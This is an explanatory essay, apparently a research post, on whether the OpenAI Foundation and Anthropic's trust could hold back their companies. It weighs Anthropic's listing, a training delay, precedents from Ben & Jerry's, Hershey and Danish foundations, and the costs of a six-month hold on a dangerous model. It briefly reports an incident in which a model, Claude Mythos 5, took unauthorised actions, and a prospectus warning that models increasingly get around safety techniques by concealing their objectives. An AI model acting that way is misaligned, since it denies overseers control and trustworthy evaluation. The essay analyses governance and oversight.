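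The directors elected by the trust evidently did not all oppose the listing. US securities law requires a majority of a company's directors to sign the registration statement, and only three of Anthropic's directors held seats that the trust does not fill, so at least one director elected by the trust must have signed. Reuters' account of the listing's governance terms, carried by KSL, includes no comment from the trustees themselves, and Anthropic declined to comment.

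The trustees had a respectable reason to support it, since the proceeds could pay for safety research or help the company survive a pause. Amodei also thinks a leading company has more power to move its rivals towards safer practices, and leading is expensive. But the trustees could have accepted these arguments and still asked for something in return, such as a restored commitment to pause. The company did not restore that commitment, whether or not they asked.

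### The six-week training delay

On 30 November, ten days after the offering closed, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the announcement as a follow-up to Amodei's September essay calling for a slowdown.

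Amodei gave two main reasons for the decision, better alignment and better security for the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it). He said no actual or suspected incident prompted it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that incidents did prompt a pause over the summer, when Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. In one of the two incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. The company announced that pause too, and the trust had no known role in it.

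In this passage, Amodei doesn't say who decided on the November delay, only that "we recently decided" to require a higher standard. "We" could include the board and the trustees, or just a few executives.

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest rival, it would be giving up half its lead. One of StanislavKrym's readers wondered whether the company was giving up anything, since it might just have finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause, announced so publicly, would probably provoke a whistleblower. An internal schedule from before the decision would show whether the pause changed the company's plans, and the trustees have the right to ask for one.

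Even a genuine delay may do little to slow AI down. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic is continuing its research and development. Its researchers can spend the six weeks improving their methods, so the training run they start in January should be better than the one they would have started in November.

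In the same essay, Lifland expects a different measure to have a larger effect. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable. The group's median estimate is that continuing this practice throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait is shorter than the training delay, but it would apply again to each new model.

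The estimate of 2 to 3 days does not fully settle whether the delay was worthwhile, though, because Amodei said its aim was security and alignment. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most. If six weeks of work prevented someone from stealing the new model, it could protect much of that lead. Outsiders cannot yet tell how much safer the weights will be in January.

Like the refusal to the Pentagon, the delay is a limited test of the trust because Amodei, the chief executive, wanted it, and he and the other founders hold a majority of the general shareholder vote. The delay would have been a much better test if Amodei had wanted to start in November and the directors had made him wait.

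### A trustee who became an executive

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had helped oversee Anthropic's leaders for about seven months when he joined them as chief global affairs officer in August. Trustees receive pay only for their time, according to Stan. An executive's job presumably pays far more and may come with stock.

During those seven months, the trust's appointees became a majority of the board in April, and the trustees chose Bernanke in July. If Cuéllar was already discussing a job during either decision, he was helping to choose the overseers of his future employer. The problem is much smaller if the talks began only in August. Anthropic could clear up most of the doubt by saying when the talks began and whether he stepped back from the trust's work during them.

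The move may have an innocent explanation. When Anthropic announced Cuéllar's appointment, it mentioned that he already planned to leave his main job as president of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. A former judge who has led two international affairs institutes is also an obvious candidate to run a company's global affairs. He gave up his seat on the trust when he took the post, and Anthropic may gain an executive who understands why the trust exists.

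That is a good defence of Cuéllar, but his example may encourage other trustees to hope for a job at the company. His departure also left the trust with only three members during most of the final preparations for the listing.

### Trustees without careers in AI safety

Critics also doubt that the trustees know enough about AI safety to challenge the company. Anthropic's reasons for the two latest appointments only partly address this concern. Daniela Amodei said Bernanke would help the company anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies, which is useful but has little to do with whether a model is safe to release. She praised the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs for following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". That quality is more relevant to a trustee disputing a risk estimate.

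Trustees without AI expertise can ask specialists for technical advice. AI safety is also a small field, and many of its experts have worked with, or hope to work for, the companies they would oversee. Trustees from outside the field may be more independent, and the "echo chambers" that Sarah Kreps described to Ortutay are a reason to include some.

The reply would be stronger if the trustees had put a specialist on the board. None of the three directors they had elected by the October filing is a specialist, including the two on the board's safety and risk committee. One of those two, Vas Narasimhan of Novartis, at least comes from an industry where a bad trial result can end a product worth billions. But if executives and testers disagreed about a model, the dispute could go to the committee and then to the trustees without reaching anyone who has made such estimates professionally.

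Such disagreements can be technical. According to Mowshowitz, the evaluator METR questioned the methods in one of Anthropic's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low. A trustee without a background in the field might reasonably accept that conclusion and miss the problem with the methods, which could matter a great deal for the next model.

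## What happened at other companies run by foundations, trusts or mission boards?

Foundations have controlled large companies for generations, especially in Denmark, and those companies tend to last longer than others. But most of these foundations want their companies to make money, so this record is weak evidence that a foundation, trust or board can make a company give up profit for a mission. The closest precedent for OpenAI and Anthropic is Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker whose independent directors were responsible for protecting its social mission from its owner. The directors could not stop sales of the ice cream in a territory where they objected to selling it, and they later lost their seats.

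### Danish industrial foundations

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that owns a business and usually has a duty to preserve it. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) followed 394 Danish companies owned by such foundations from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 others. The foundation-owned companies averaged 817 employees and the others 38, so the study also compared them separately with large companies and with family firms.

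Researchers estimated that a foundation-owned company had a 30% chance of surviving past the age of 40, compared with 10% for other companies. Foundation-owned companies also borrowed less, financing 52% of their assets with equity, compared with 42% at other companies. Their managers left less often, after adjusting for the number of managers at each company. On an index of long-term behaviour in investment, employment and finance, foundation-owned companies scored only slightly higher, at 0.48 compared with 0.46.

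Family firms are the most useful comparison, because families also tend to keep their companies. Foundation-owned companies still had less debt and more stable ownership than family firms, but they were no less likely to close or be taken over. Some of the apparent benefit of foundations may therefore come from having any committed owner.

The evidence on profit is mixed. Thomsen and colleagues did not test whether patience increased profits, though they cite earlier studies to argue that foundation-owned companies compete successfully. *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* reports that these firms perform somewhat worse financially than similar family firms. Still, foundation ownership does not seem to ruin companies, which is surprising to economists who expect managers to become lazy when no owner stands to gain from their work.

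*ACLE Law & Economics Seminars Amsterdam* (Tinbergen Institute, 2012) describes a study by Henry Hansmann of Yale and Steen Thomsen of 121 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. They found that companies did better financially when there was more "managerial distance", roughly how separate a foundation's board is from the company it owns. OpenAI has very little of this distance, since nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The Danish result concerns profit rather than safety, but directors are badly placed to assess either when they have to judge their own decisions.

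### Why survival rates can mislead

A foundation typically receives a company late in the founder's life, perhaps 30 years after the company started. Suppose 100 companies open in the same year and 20 are still in business 30 years later, when a foundation receives one of them. If we count from the year the company opened, foundation ownership has a 100% survival rate over 30 years, even though the foundation owned the company for none of that time.

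Thomsen and colleagues recognise this problem, and their figures for older companies partly address it. Among companies that reached age 30, 80% of the ordinary ones had disappeared by age 60, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones.

Caution may still lead to foundation ownership, rather than the other way round, because founders choose the structure. A founder who wants a company to last for ever probably already runs it cautiously, and is unlikely to leave a failing business to a foundation. The company also needs enough equity and cash to pay for much of its own growth, because a foundation that wants to keep control can't keep selling shares. The researchers say that separating the two explanations would take a different kind of study, and they advise against forcing companies to adopt the structure.

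Even a perfect study of company survival would not show whether foundation control works for AI developers. A Danish foundation that keeps its company alive is doing its job, but a mission body at an AI developer may have to put the company's survival at risk, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023.

### Ben & Jerry's independent board

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an unusual board. Fried and Reiter (2026) describe the terms in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, a Harvard Law School paper. Nine of the eleven directors were independent of Unilever, and only they could choose their successors or remove one another. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and brand, and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

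The arrangement worked quietly for about two decades. In a later lawsuit, the board said it had persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont. If so, the board got Unilever to accept a cost for the sake of a town.

A public fight began in July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of its Israeli manufacturer, Avi Zinger, because it no longer wanted its ice cream sold in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever objected, and the chief executive it had appointed to run Ben & Jerry's added a promise, without the independent directors' approval, to stay in Israel under a different arrangement. At least half a dozen US states then ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities.

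In June 2022, Unilever gave Zinger permanent rights to sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names. Ben & Jerry's directors sued, and the settlement included payments to human rights groups and Palestinian almond farmers. They sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of breaking the settlement and censoring Ben & Jerry's statements. Unilever denied the accusations.

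Unilever also controlled funding for the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity. It stopped that funding in June 2025, saying the trustees had resisted an audit. A year later the charity said its operations were at risk, while the new parent company said it was committed to funding the charity (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

Ben & Jerry's new parent was The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which Unilever spun off in December 2025. As it took over, Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that applied to directors already serving, which removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees.

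On 21 August 2026, a federal judge dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that he found the merger agreement did not let the independent directors sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They could still challenge the new eligibility rules, so Magnum's method of removing directors may prove unlawful.

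Five days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the charity. In *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), co-founder Ben Cohen said the appointments were improper, while a company spokesperson said they followed the merger agreement. In September, Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reported Magnum's accusations against Mittal, who is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation.

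### The Hershey Trust's attempted sale

The Hershey Trust, which supports a school for children in need, has roughly 80% of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey and appoints every director. In July 2002, news broke that the trustees wanted to sell the company. Selling was sensible because more than half of the school's wealth depended on one stock, and buyers were willing to pay far above the market price.

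Residents of Hershey opposed the sale because they feared the town would lose jobs. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to stop it, using the state's power to supervise charities. A judge issued an injunction in early September. Two weeks later the trustees voted 10 to 7 to abandon the sale, turning down a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing gum maker Wrigley.

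Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008) that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, and they thought it also left the schoolchildren worse off. The block did override investors, but a state official imposed it on a mission body that wanted to sell. The trust controlled the board but still could not sell, because the court had power over the trustees.

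The case gives reason to doubt that attorneys general will protect the public from AI companies. Fisher acted quickly and succeeded, but he served the voters of one state at the expense of the charity's own beneficiaries. An attorney general who can stop a company from leaving town might also stop a mission body from making a decision that eliminates local jobs.

### The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaces the board

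The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 77% of the votes in the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, though only about 28% of the shares. In 2025 the company was losing market share in weight-loss drugs to Eli Lilly, and its share price had fallen by more than half from its 2024 peak. The Foundation wanted to replace more directors, and sooner, than the board did.

On 21 October, Novo Nordisk announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors would leave. On 14 November, shareholders elected the Foundation's candidates to the board. They chose the Foundation's own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, to lead it. Investors other than the Foundation did not have the votes to stop this.

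This is the clearest example of a foundation getting its way against a sitting board, and it took less than four weeks from the announcement. But the Foundation was trying to make the company more successful, which most investors also wanted. Staff weren't threatening to leave over lost pay, and lenders weren't threatening to withhold money. Putting the Foundation's chair in charge of the company also reduced the managerial distance that Hansmann and Thomsen associated with better performance.

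### Patagonia without investors

Patagonia, which makes outdoor clothing, has a structure closer to Anthropic's. In 2022 its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave all the voting shares to the Patagonia Purpose Trust, which exists to protect the company's values. They gave all the other shares to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends the company's spare profits on the environment. The family still guides all three organisations.

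If the trustees decided to drop a profitable fabric because it polluted rivers, no investor would lose money. The Holdfast Collective would have less to spend, but it shares the trust's environmental aims. A purpose trust can therefore control a company without fighting shareholders, provided the company doesn't need outside investors. No public conflict has tested the arrangement.

### The Harvard paper's case against mission guardians

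Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter argue that mission bodies can do too much as well as too little. They use the term "guardians" for people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. They worry that guardians, who answer to nobody, may harm both investors and their own cause, a danger they call "Ben & Jerry's risk". Critics usually worry instead that guardians will give in to financial pressure.

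They count only three companies whose guardians had a mission that conflicted sharply with investors' interests from the start: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. On their account, the guardians failed at the first two. Ben & Jerry's directors were left with a licensee who could sell in the West Bank permanently, and OpenAI's directors lost their seats while Sam Altman kept his job. Hershey and Novo Nordisk are not counterexamples, because their controlling bodies need the companies' profits to carry out their missions.

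Fried and Reiter view Anthropic more favorably because a supermajority of stockholders could remove its trustees' powers. They also found a clause in the charter, as it stood before the listing, under which some decisions could require approval from the preferred investors' director or at least 61% of the board. The trust's four directors out of seven make up only 57%, so they might have been able to block such decisions but not to force them through.

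Their warning about unaccountable people is reasonable, especially over decades, since nobody in 2000 chose Ben & Jerry's directors for their views on the Middle East. But two failures are a small sample, and the financial damage at Ben & Jerry's is hard to measure. The paper puts the early fall in Unilever's market value at almost $10 billion, while *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) gives $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Unilever had also published disappointing results that July, and neither figure isolates the effect of the boycott. Fried has disclosed working as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

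I think the Ben & Jerry's case supports giving guardians fewer responsibilities, with full control over each, at least as well as it supports Fried and Reiter's conclusion that guardians should be easier to remove. The directors could start a dispute with Unilever but didn't have enough power to win it. If they had owned the trademarks, Unilever could not have given Zinger the Hebrew and Arabic names. If they had appointed the chief executive, he would have had less reason to add a promise they opposed.

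They also attribute Altman's dismissal partly to safety concerns, though the directors later testified mainly about his candour. The directors failed to keep him out, but it is less clear that their attempt set back safety.

Fried and Reiter defend the stockholders' power to remove guardians on the hopeful assumption that investors would not use it when humanity was actually at risk. Yet in the paper's example of the dangerous model, shareholders who fully accept the 1% estimate still expect to gain $5 billion from releasing it, so they could want the trustees gone without being reckless or misinformed. Fried and Reiter concede that the power makes guardians more likely to do too little, and say they do not know whether having guardians whom investors cannot remove is good for society in OpenAI's case.

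### What the successful bodies had

Only the Novo Nordisk Foundation won an open conflict with the people running its company.

| Body | Power over the board | Source of money | Outside shareholders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's independent directors | Nine of eleven seats, but limited powers | The owner | Yes, through the parent company | Lost the West Bank dispute and their seats |
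| Hershey Trust | Appoints every director | Dividends and other investments | Yes | Gave up the sale after a court order |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | About 77% of shareholder votes | Dividends and other investments | Yes | Replaced most of the directors whom shareholders elect |
| Patagonia Purpose Trust | All the votes | An allied nonprofit receives the profits | No | No known conflict |

A voting majority mattered when the board it controlled had full powers. Ben & Jerry's directors had a larger majority than Anthropic's trust has, but they could not dismiss the chief executive or decide how to spend the company's money. The boards that the two AI bodies elect can do both.

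A foundation or trust with its own income is better able to survive a dispute with the company. Hershey and Novo Nordisk cannot withhold dividends from their controlling owners without also withholding them from other shareholders, whereas Unilever could stop paying the Ben & Jerry's charity. The OpenAI Foundation owns shares it can sell. As Fried and Reiter understand it, Anthropic's trust depends on the company for a modest budget to cover its expenses. A guaranteed payment would therefore matter if the trustees needed their own lawyers or technical experts. The disadvantage of dividends is that they give a foundation or trust a reason to want higher profits.

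Having no outside shareholders removes the main conflict. It is probably the most reliable protection of the three, and the hardest for an AI developer to copy.

### Why AI developers are a harder case

Patagonia expected to pay out about $100 million a year in profits it did not reinvest, and the typical Danish foundation-owned company funds its growth largely from its own earnings. Leading AI developers need far more capital, so they take money from investors who may object when a foundation, trust or mission board slows the company down. A foundation that refused to sell shares would keep control, but its company might fall too far behind competitors for that control to matter.

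An AI developer's trustees also have less time to act. Ben & Jerry's and its owners have been fighting in public for more than five years. Novo Nordisk changed its directors in four weeks, which was fast, but that would be far too slow to stop a model due for release within days. Fried told Gioino that needing the trust's agreement could "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. That is a drawback for an investor, but a delay may be exactly what someone worried about a dangerous release wants, as long as the trustees hear about the release in time.

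One company's restraint also achieves little if others do what it gave up. Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence, but Unilever granted him permanent rights and he kept selling the ice cream. Fried and Reiter doubt that guardians at only one or two AI companies would do much good, because competitors would take up whatever those companies abandoned.

The biggest difference is who bears the loss when a mission body fails. Even if Ben & Jerry's directors cost Unilever's investors the full $10 billion, those investors had bought shares in a company that agreed to the arrangement. The dangerous model carries an expected loss of $50 billion, nearly all of it for people who agreed to nothing. An investor could reasonably see Ben & Jerry's as a warning against guardians, but a member of the public could accept the same facts and still prefer guardians who sometimes cost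 investors too much.

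## Could either body block a decision worth billions to investors?

Either body could probably sustain a six-month hold on a new model if enough directors supported it, and both companies have the cash to survive the wait. The OpenAI Foundation has the simpler legal route, because one of its committees can refuse a release. Anthropic's trust has to win a vote on the company's board, but Anthropic has far more money to cover a delay. Either body would find it much harder to impose a halt of several years or a surrender to a competitor.

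### A disputed risk estimate

Suppose the dangerous model from the earlier example is ready and the executives plan to release it in three weeks. The testers still put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, but the executives put it at 0.1%. Six months of work on safeguards would remove the risk.

Releasing immediately is better for the world as well as for investors if the risk is 0.1%, as the executives estimate, but the company should wait if it is 1%, as the testers estimate. The break-even risk is 0.4%, where the expected damage equals the $20 billion gain from releasing now. Someone who gives the testers a one-in-three chance of being right, and the executives two in three, would put the risk at exactly 0.4%. A trustee or director could therefore think the executives are probably right and still have good reason to insist on a hold.

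More testing might not settle a dispute over whether to release a model, and a body that waits for proof may get it only after the release. As Nolan reports, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this may reduce its ability to measure their alignment.

### The hold at OpenAI

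Under OpenAI's 2025 safety rules, the testers' estimate would go to an internal advisory group and then to the company's leaders. The leaders might send the Safety and Security Committee their own figure of 0.1% and put the testers' figure in an appendix. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, would have to notice the testers' figure and ask them to explain it.

If he did so in the first week, the committee could halt the release without dismissing anyone. Assuming it has five members and decides by simple majority, three votes would be enough. The executives could then ask the Foundation's full board to change the committee's members or powers, which would presumably take six of the eleven directors. If all five committee members opposed the change, they would need only one more director to defeat it. If the committee had split three to two, the majority would need three more.

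This second vote would probably decide the matter. Directors who overruled their own safety committee would have to explain why the mission required it, while California is already suing the Foundation.

Even if the committee won, the executives could keep reopening the question. They might bring new test results in the second week and propose releasing the model to a few hundred customers in the fourth. Each request could be reasonable, but together they could shorten a six-month hold to two months. The committee would be in a stronger position if it had written down at the start what evidence would end the hold.

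### The hold at Anthropic

Anthropic's trustees would probably hear of the danger through Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, their appointees on the board's safety and risk committee. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the trustees as having expertise in several fields, including AI safety. None of the current four made a career in that field, so they would need to find an independent specialist within days.

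The trustees need a majority of the directors to vote for a hold. If one of the trust's four seats is still empty, as it was in October, the directors it elected could only tie the vote. The trustees would have to persuade one of Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, or fill the empty seat. They could hardly recruit, approve and brief a new director in three weeks unless they already had someone in mind. It might be wiser to ask first for a short postponement, which the executives could accept without conceding the argument.

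If the trustees found a fourth vote and the board ordered the hold, Dario Amodei would probably comply, because he recently chose to delay training. If he refused, the directors would have to dismiss him, and that decision would be much harder to sustain. Anthropic would probably also have to tell investors about such a long delay, so the share price would react in the first week. Founders and employees who opposed the hold could try to change the trust's powers, although changing them might take most of the six months.

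### What six months would cost

Both companies would keep selling their existing models during the hold, so they would mainly lose growth. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 rose by almost 50% at OpenAI and by about 47% at Anthropic. The table below assumes more cautiously that the new model would have raised revenue by 25% a quarter. It compares that growth with revenue staying at the third-quarter level and with revenue falling by 25% a quarter because customers leave for rivals.

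| Over two quarters | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue with an immediate release | $47.8 billion | $28.1 billion |
| Revenue if sales stay level | $34.0 billion | $20.0 billion |
| Revenue if sales fall 25% a quarter | $22.3 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Revenue lost because of the hold | $14 billion to $26 billion | $8 billion to $15 billion |

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than two months of sales at the third-quarter rate.

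Shareholders could lose much more than this on paper. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, according to Zinner. A fall back to the offering price of $83 would erase about $106 billion of market value, four times the worst revenue loss in the table. Investors would be angry, but Anthropic could still pay its bills because it has already sold the shares and would lose no cash.

### How long the cash would last

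Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before its listing, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and the accompanying private sale. Together, that is roughly $248 billion. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the twelve months after 30 September, or about $35 billion in six months.

OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus, so its financial figures come from press reports. It had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, according to *OpenAI账面超千亿现金，照现在的烧钱速度还能撑多久？* (慢富生活, 2026), an AI-written article that credits the Chinese news service Cailian Press. *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (The Information, 2026) reports that the company is on course to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027.

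No official figure exists for OpenAI's computing payments due within a year, but its total spending gives an upper limit. 慢富生活 gives a revenue forecast of $105 billion for 2027. Adding the expected $40 billion shortfall implies total spending of about $145 billion, including chips and salaries, or roughly $73 billion in six months. Much of that spending depends on growth that a hold might prevent.

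A cash reserve lasts until the gap between spending and revenue uses it up. The next table assumes that OpenAI spends $24 billion a quarter, equal to its recent revenue plus its average shortfall since March. It assumes that Anthropic spends $35 billion a quarter, equal to its third-quarter operating costs plus one-fourth of the $70.7 billion. The Anthropic figure counts some computing costs twice, so Anthropic's results are probably too low.

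| Revenue during the hold | Anthropic's cash lasts | OpenAI's cash lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the third-quarter level | 40 months | 21 months |
| Falls by half | 27 months | 15 months |
| Falls to nothing | 21 months | 12 months |

In every row of the table, the company has enough cash to last through a six-month hold. If it had only two months of cash, its next lender could insist on a release, and the board would have to agree or risk bankruptcy. With a year or more, the directors could refuse and look for money elsewhere. In practice they would have less time than the table suggests, because suppliers and lenders would protect themselves long before the cash ran out.

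OpenAI is more exposed because it will need investors again. Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) reports that a July investor presentation projected the company would use up $278 billion in cash. Even allowing for what it has already spent, it would need to raise more than $100 billion. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) reports that the company has cut its current fundraising target to $20 billion. If the hold began during those negotiations, investors could make their money conditional on a release, as SoftBank made part of its investment conditional on the recapitalization.

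Anthropic does not need to raise money this year. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under long contracts. With no new model to serve, Anthropic could probably rent less of this capacity and might even save money.

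### Amoral drift

Legal scholars call a company's loss of social purpose under commercial pressure "amoral drift", a term used by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. In their account, a bidder offers a high price for a public company and plans to run it more profitably but more harmfully. Suppose a shareholder would gain $1,000 by selling and would give up $50,000 to prevent the harm. If her decision has a one in a thousand chance of changing the outcome, she counts the harm as $50, so she sells. Other shareholders reason the same way. Directors who see this coming adopt the harmful strategy themselves, before a bidder can replace them.

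Outside shareholders cannot take control of the board at either OpenAI or Anthropic. But soon after OpenAI's 2023 crisis, the law professor Roberto Tallarita argued that a company serious about its social purpose must limit the power of executives as well as investors, according to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023).

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, extends the argument to employees and suppliers. It calls them "superstakeholders" when they own shares in a company that cannot operate without them. An ordinary shareholder who objects to a blocked decision can sell, but a research team can leave and a cloud provider can stop providing computers. Owning shares also changes what these groups want. An employee paid only a salary prefers a stable company, while one with a large stake may accept more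 risk for a chance at a fortune. The chapter concludes that both companies defended themselves against shareholders but left their missions exposed to superstakeholders, who have more leverage.

The 2023 staff revolt fits this theory well, but the chapter's explanation of it is openly speculative. A hold would provoke employees less than the dismissal of a popular chief executive did. Most likely, a few dozen senior researchers would leave one at a time for a company that is still releasing models. Losing them could hurt more than the lost revenue, but it would not force a decision within five days.

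The chapter also relies partly on the assumption that startups pay employees and suppliers in shares because they have little cash and banks will not lend to them. This no longer fits Anthropic, which has $248 billion and can pay people to stay. It fits OpenAI better, since OpenAI loses money, needs new investors and relies on outside computing capacity. The chapter quotes Sam Altman as saying in 2023 that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

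### Suppliers who are also owners and lenders

Some of Anthropic's suppliers also own its shares, which gives them mixed interests. Broadcom sells it computing equipment, offers to lend it money for the rent and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November, according to Zinner. Rijo puts Anthropic's spending commitment to Google's cloud at about $121.3 billion, and Google's stake in Anthropic was worth about $200 billion at the offering price. A 10% fall in the share price would cut the paper value of that stake by about $20 billion, so Google would have reason to complain about a hold.

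But Google also wants Anthropic to remain a paying customer for years, and a catastrophe could ruin Anthropic. Google sells its own AI models too, and might win business while Anthropic delayed a release. A theory in which all superstakeholders push for faster releases leaves out these conflicting interests.

The contracts probably matter more than the complaints. Kahn counts at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases, and Anthropic owes much of this whether or not it uses the computers. Suppliers would stay calm during a short hold because they would still be paid. During a long one, they would begin to doubt the later payments and use whatever rights the contracts give them.

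Anthropic reduced one of these risks when it listed. Google and AMD had promised it financing that depended on conditions such as revenue or the delivery of chips, and their share purchases turned $12.5 billion of that into cash. They cannot withhold money that Anthropic already has, so the trust's directors have a little more freedom than they did in October. Another $10 billion from Google still depends on conditions that a hold could make harder to meet.

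### Lawsuits and government demands

A shareholder lawsuit over a blocked release would probably fail because both boards have broad freedom to put the public first. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that stockholders might sue Anthropic's trustees for harming the company, though presumably not for permitting an unsafe and profitable release. This gives trustees who want to avoid lawsuits a reason to approve such a release.

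Investors might have a better case if they had bought shares shortly before the hold and could show that the company had hidden the testers' estimate. That lawsuit would be about disclosure, so the directors' freedom to balance interests would not be a defence.

The government could be a more difficult opponent. President Trump said in February that he had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused the Pentagon's terms. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it. In September a divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing. The dispute has already lasted longer than the six-month hold would.

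The Pentagon might want the dangerous model to defend military networks even though the public cannot have it. The trustees or the committee would then have to decide whether the hold covers government use. If they refuse, officials might threaten contracts, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that such a conflict can also drive away private customers. Alternatively, a regulator who agreed with the testers might press every company to wait, and the hold would then cost much less.

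### Rivals who release anyway

If a competitor releases a similar model in the second month, the executives will say that the hold no longer protects anyone. Whether they are right depends on the danger. If the danger is that criminals could get help with a weapon, the hold prevents little, because they could get the same help from the competitor's model. If the danger is that the model might attack computer systems on its own, the hold still reduces the risk, because each released model could attack separately.

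The commercial cost of waiting may also be rising. Rijo reports that Anthropic expects it may "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress. If research goes twice as fast, a company that waits six months falls as far behind as it once would have in a year, and the table's estimates of lost revenue become too low. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as a warning that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development alone, and that it expects to lose to rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI.

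The company could limit the damage by withholding the model from customers while its own researchers kept using it. That would preserve most of its technical lead but would be a poor compromise if the testers were worried about what the model might do inside the company.

### Five decisions, from a delay to a surrender

Of the costly decisions, a six-month hold is the easiest to sustain. The assessments below assume that the body knows about the danger and wants to act.

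| Decision | Whose help the body needs | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a release by six months | Executives, for a short time | Likely to stand if a majority of the Foundation's board supports it | Likely to stand with four directors' votes |
| Dismiss the chief executive | A successor and the senior staff | Possible with good preparation | Possible, but he would remain a director and founder |
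| Halt new models for several years | Staff, customers, suppliers and lenders | Unlikely unless rivals also stop | Unlikely, though its cash would last longer |
| Block an action that could change the whole world | Everyone who could carry it out | Possible once, unreliable over time | The same |
| Yield to a rival and help it | The rival, staff, investors and probably regulators | Very unlikely | Anthropic has no known equivalent promise |

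A board can dismiss a chief executive with a single vote, but doing so creates an opponent who knows the company well. This would be especially awkward at Anthropic, because Dario Amodei would keep his board seat and his say in the founders' majority vote, which he could use to help overrule the trust.

Limited cash reserves would make a halt of several years difficult. OpenAI's money would last 21 months if revenue held steady, but revenue would fall sooner because customers could buy better models elsewhere. Anthropic has more time, but its $895.4 billion in commitments and leases is more than three times its cash. A long halt is realistic only if competitors have to stop as well.

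Letting a model design its successors with almost no human supervision might change the whole world. The Foundation's committee or the trust's directors could forbid this just as they could forbid a release. But researchers could loosen supervision in small steps that nobody calls a decision, whereas a release has a date and customers notice it. Either body would also have to succeed every time. If it had a 90% chance of stopping each of ten such attempts, the chance of stopping all ten would be only 35%. Approving the action would be easy, perhaps too easy, because the executives, investors and many of the staff would already want it.

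### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

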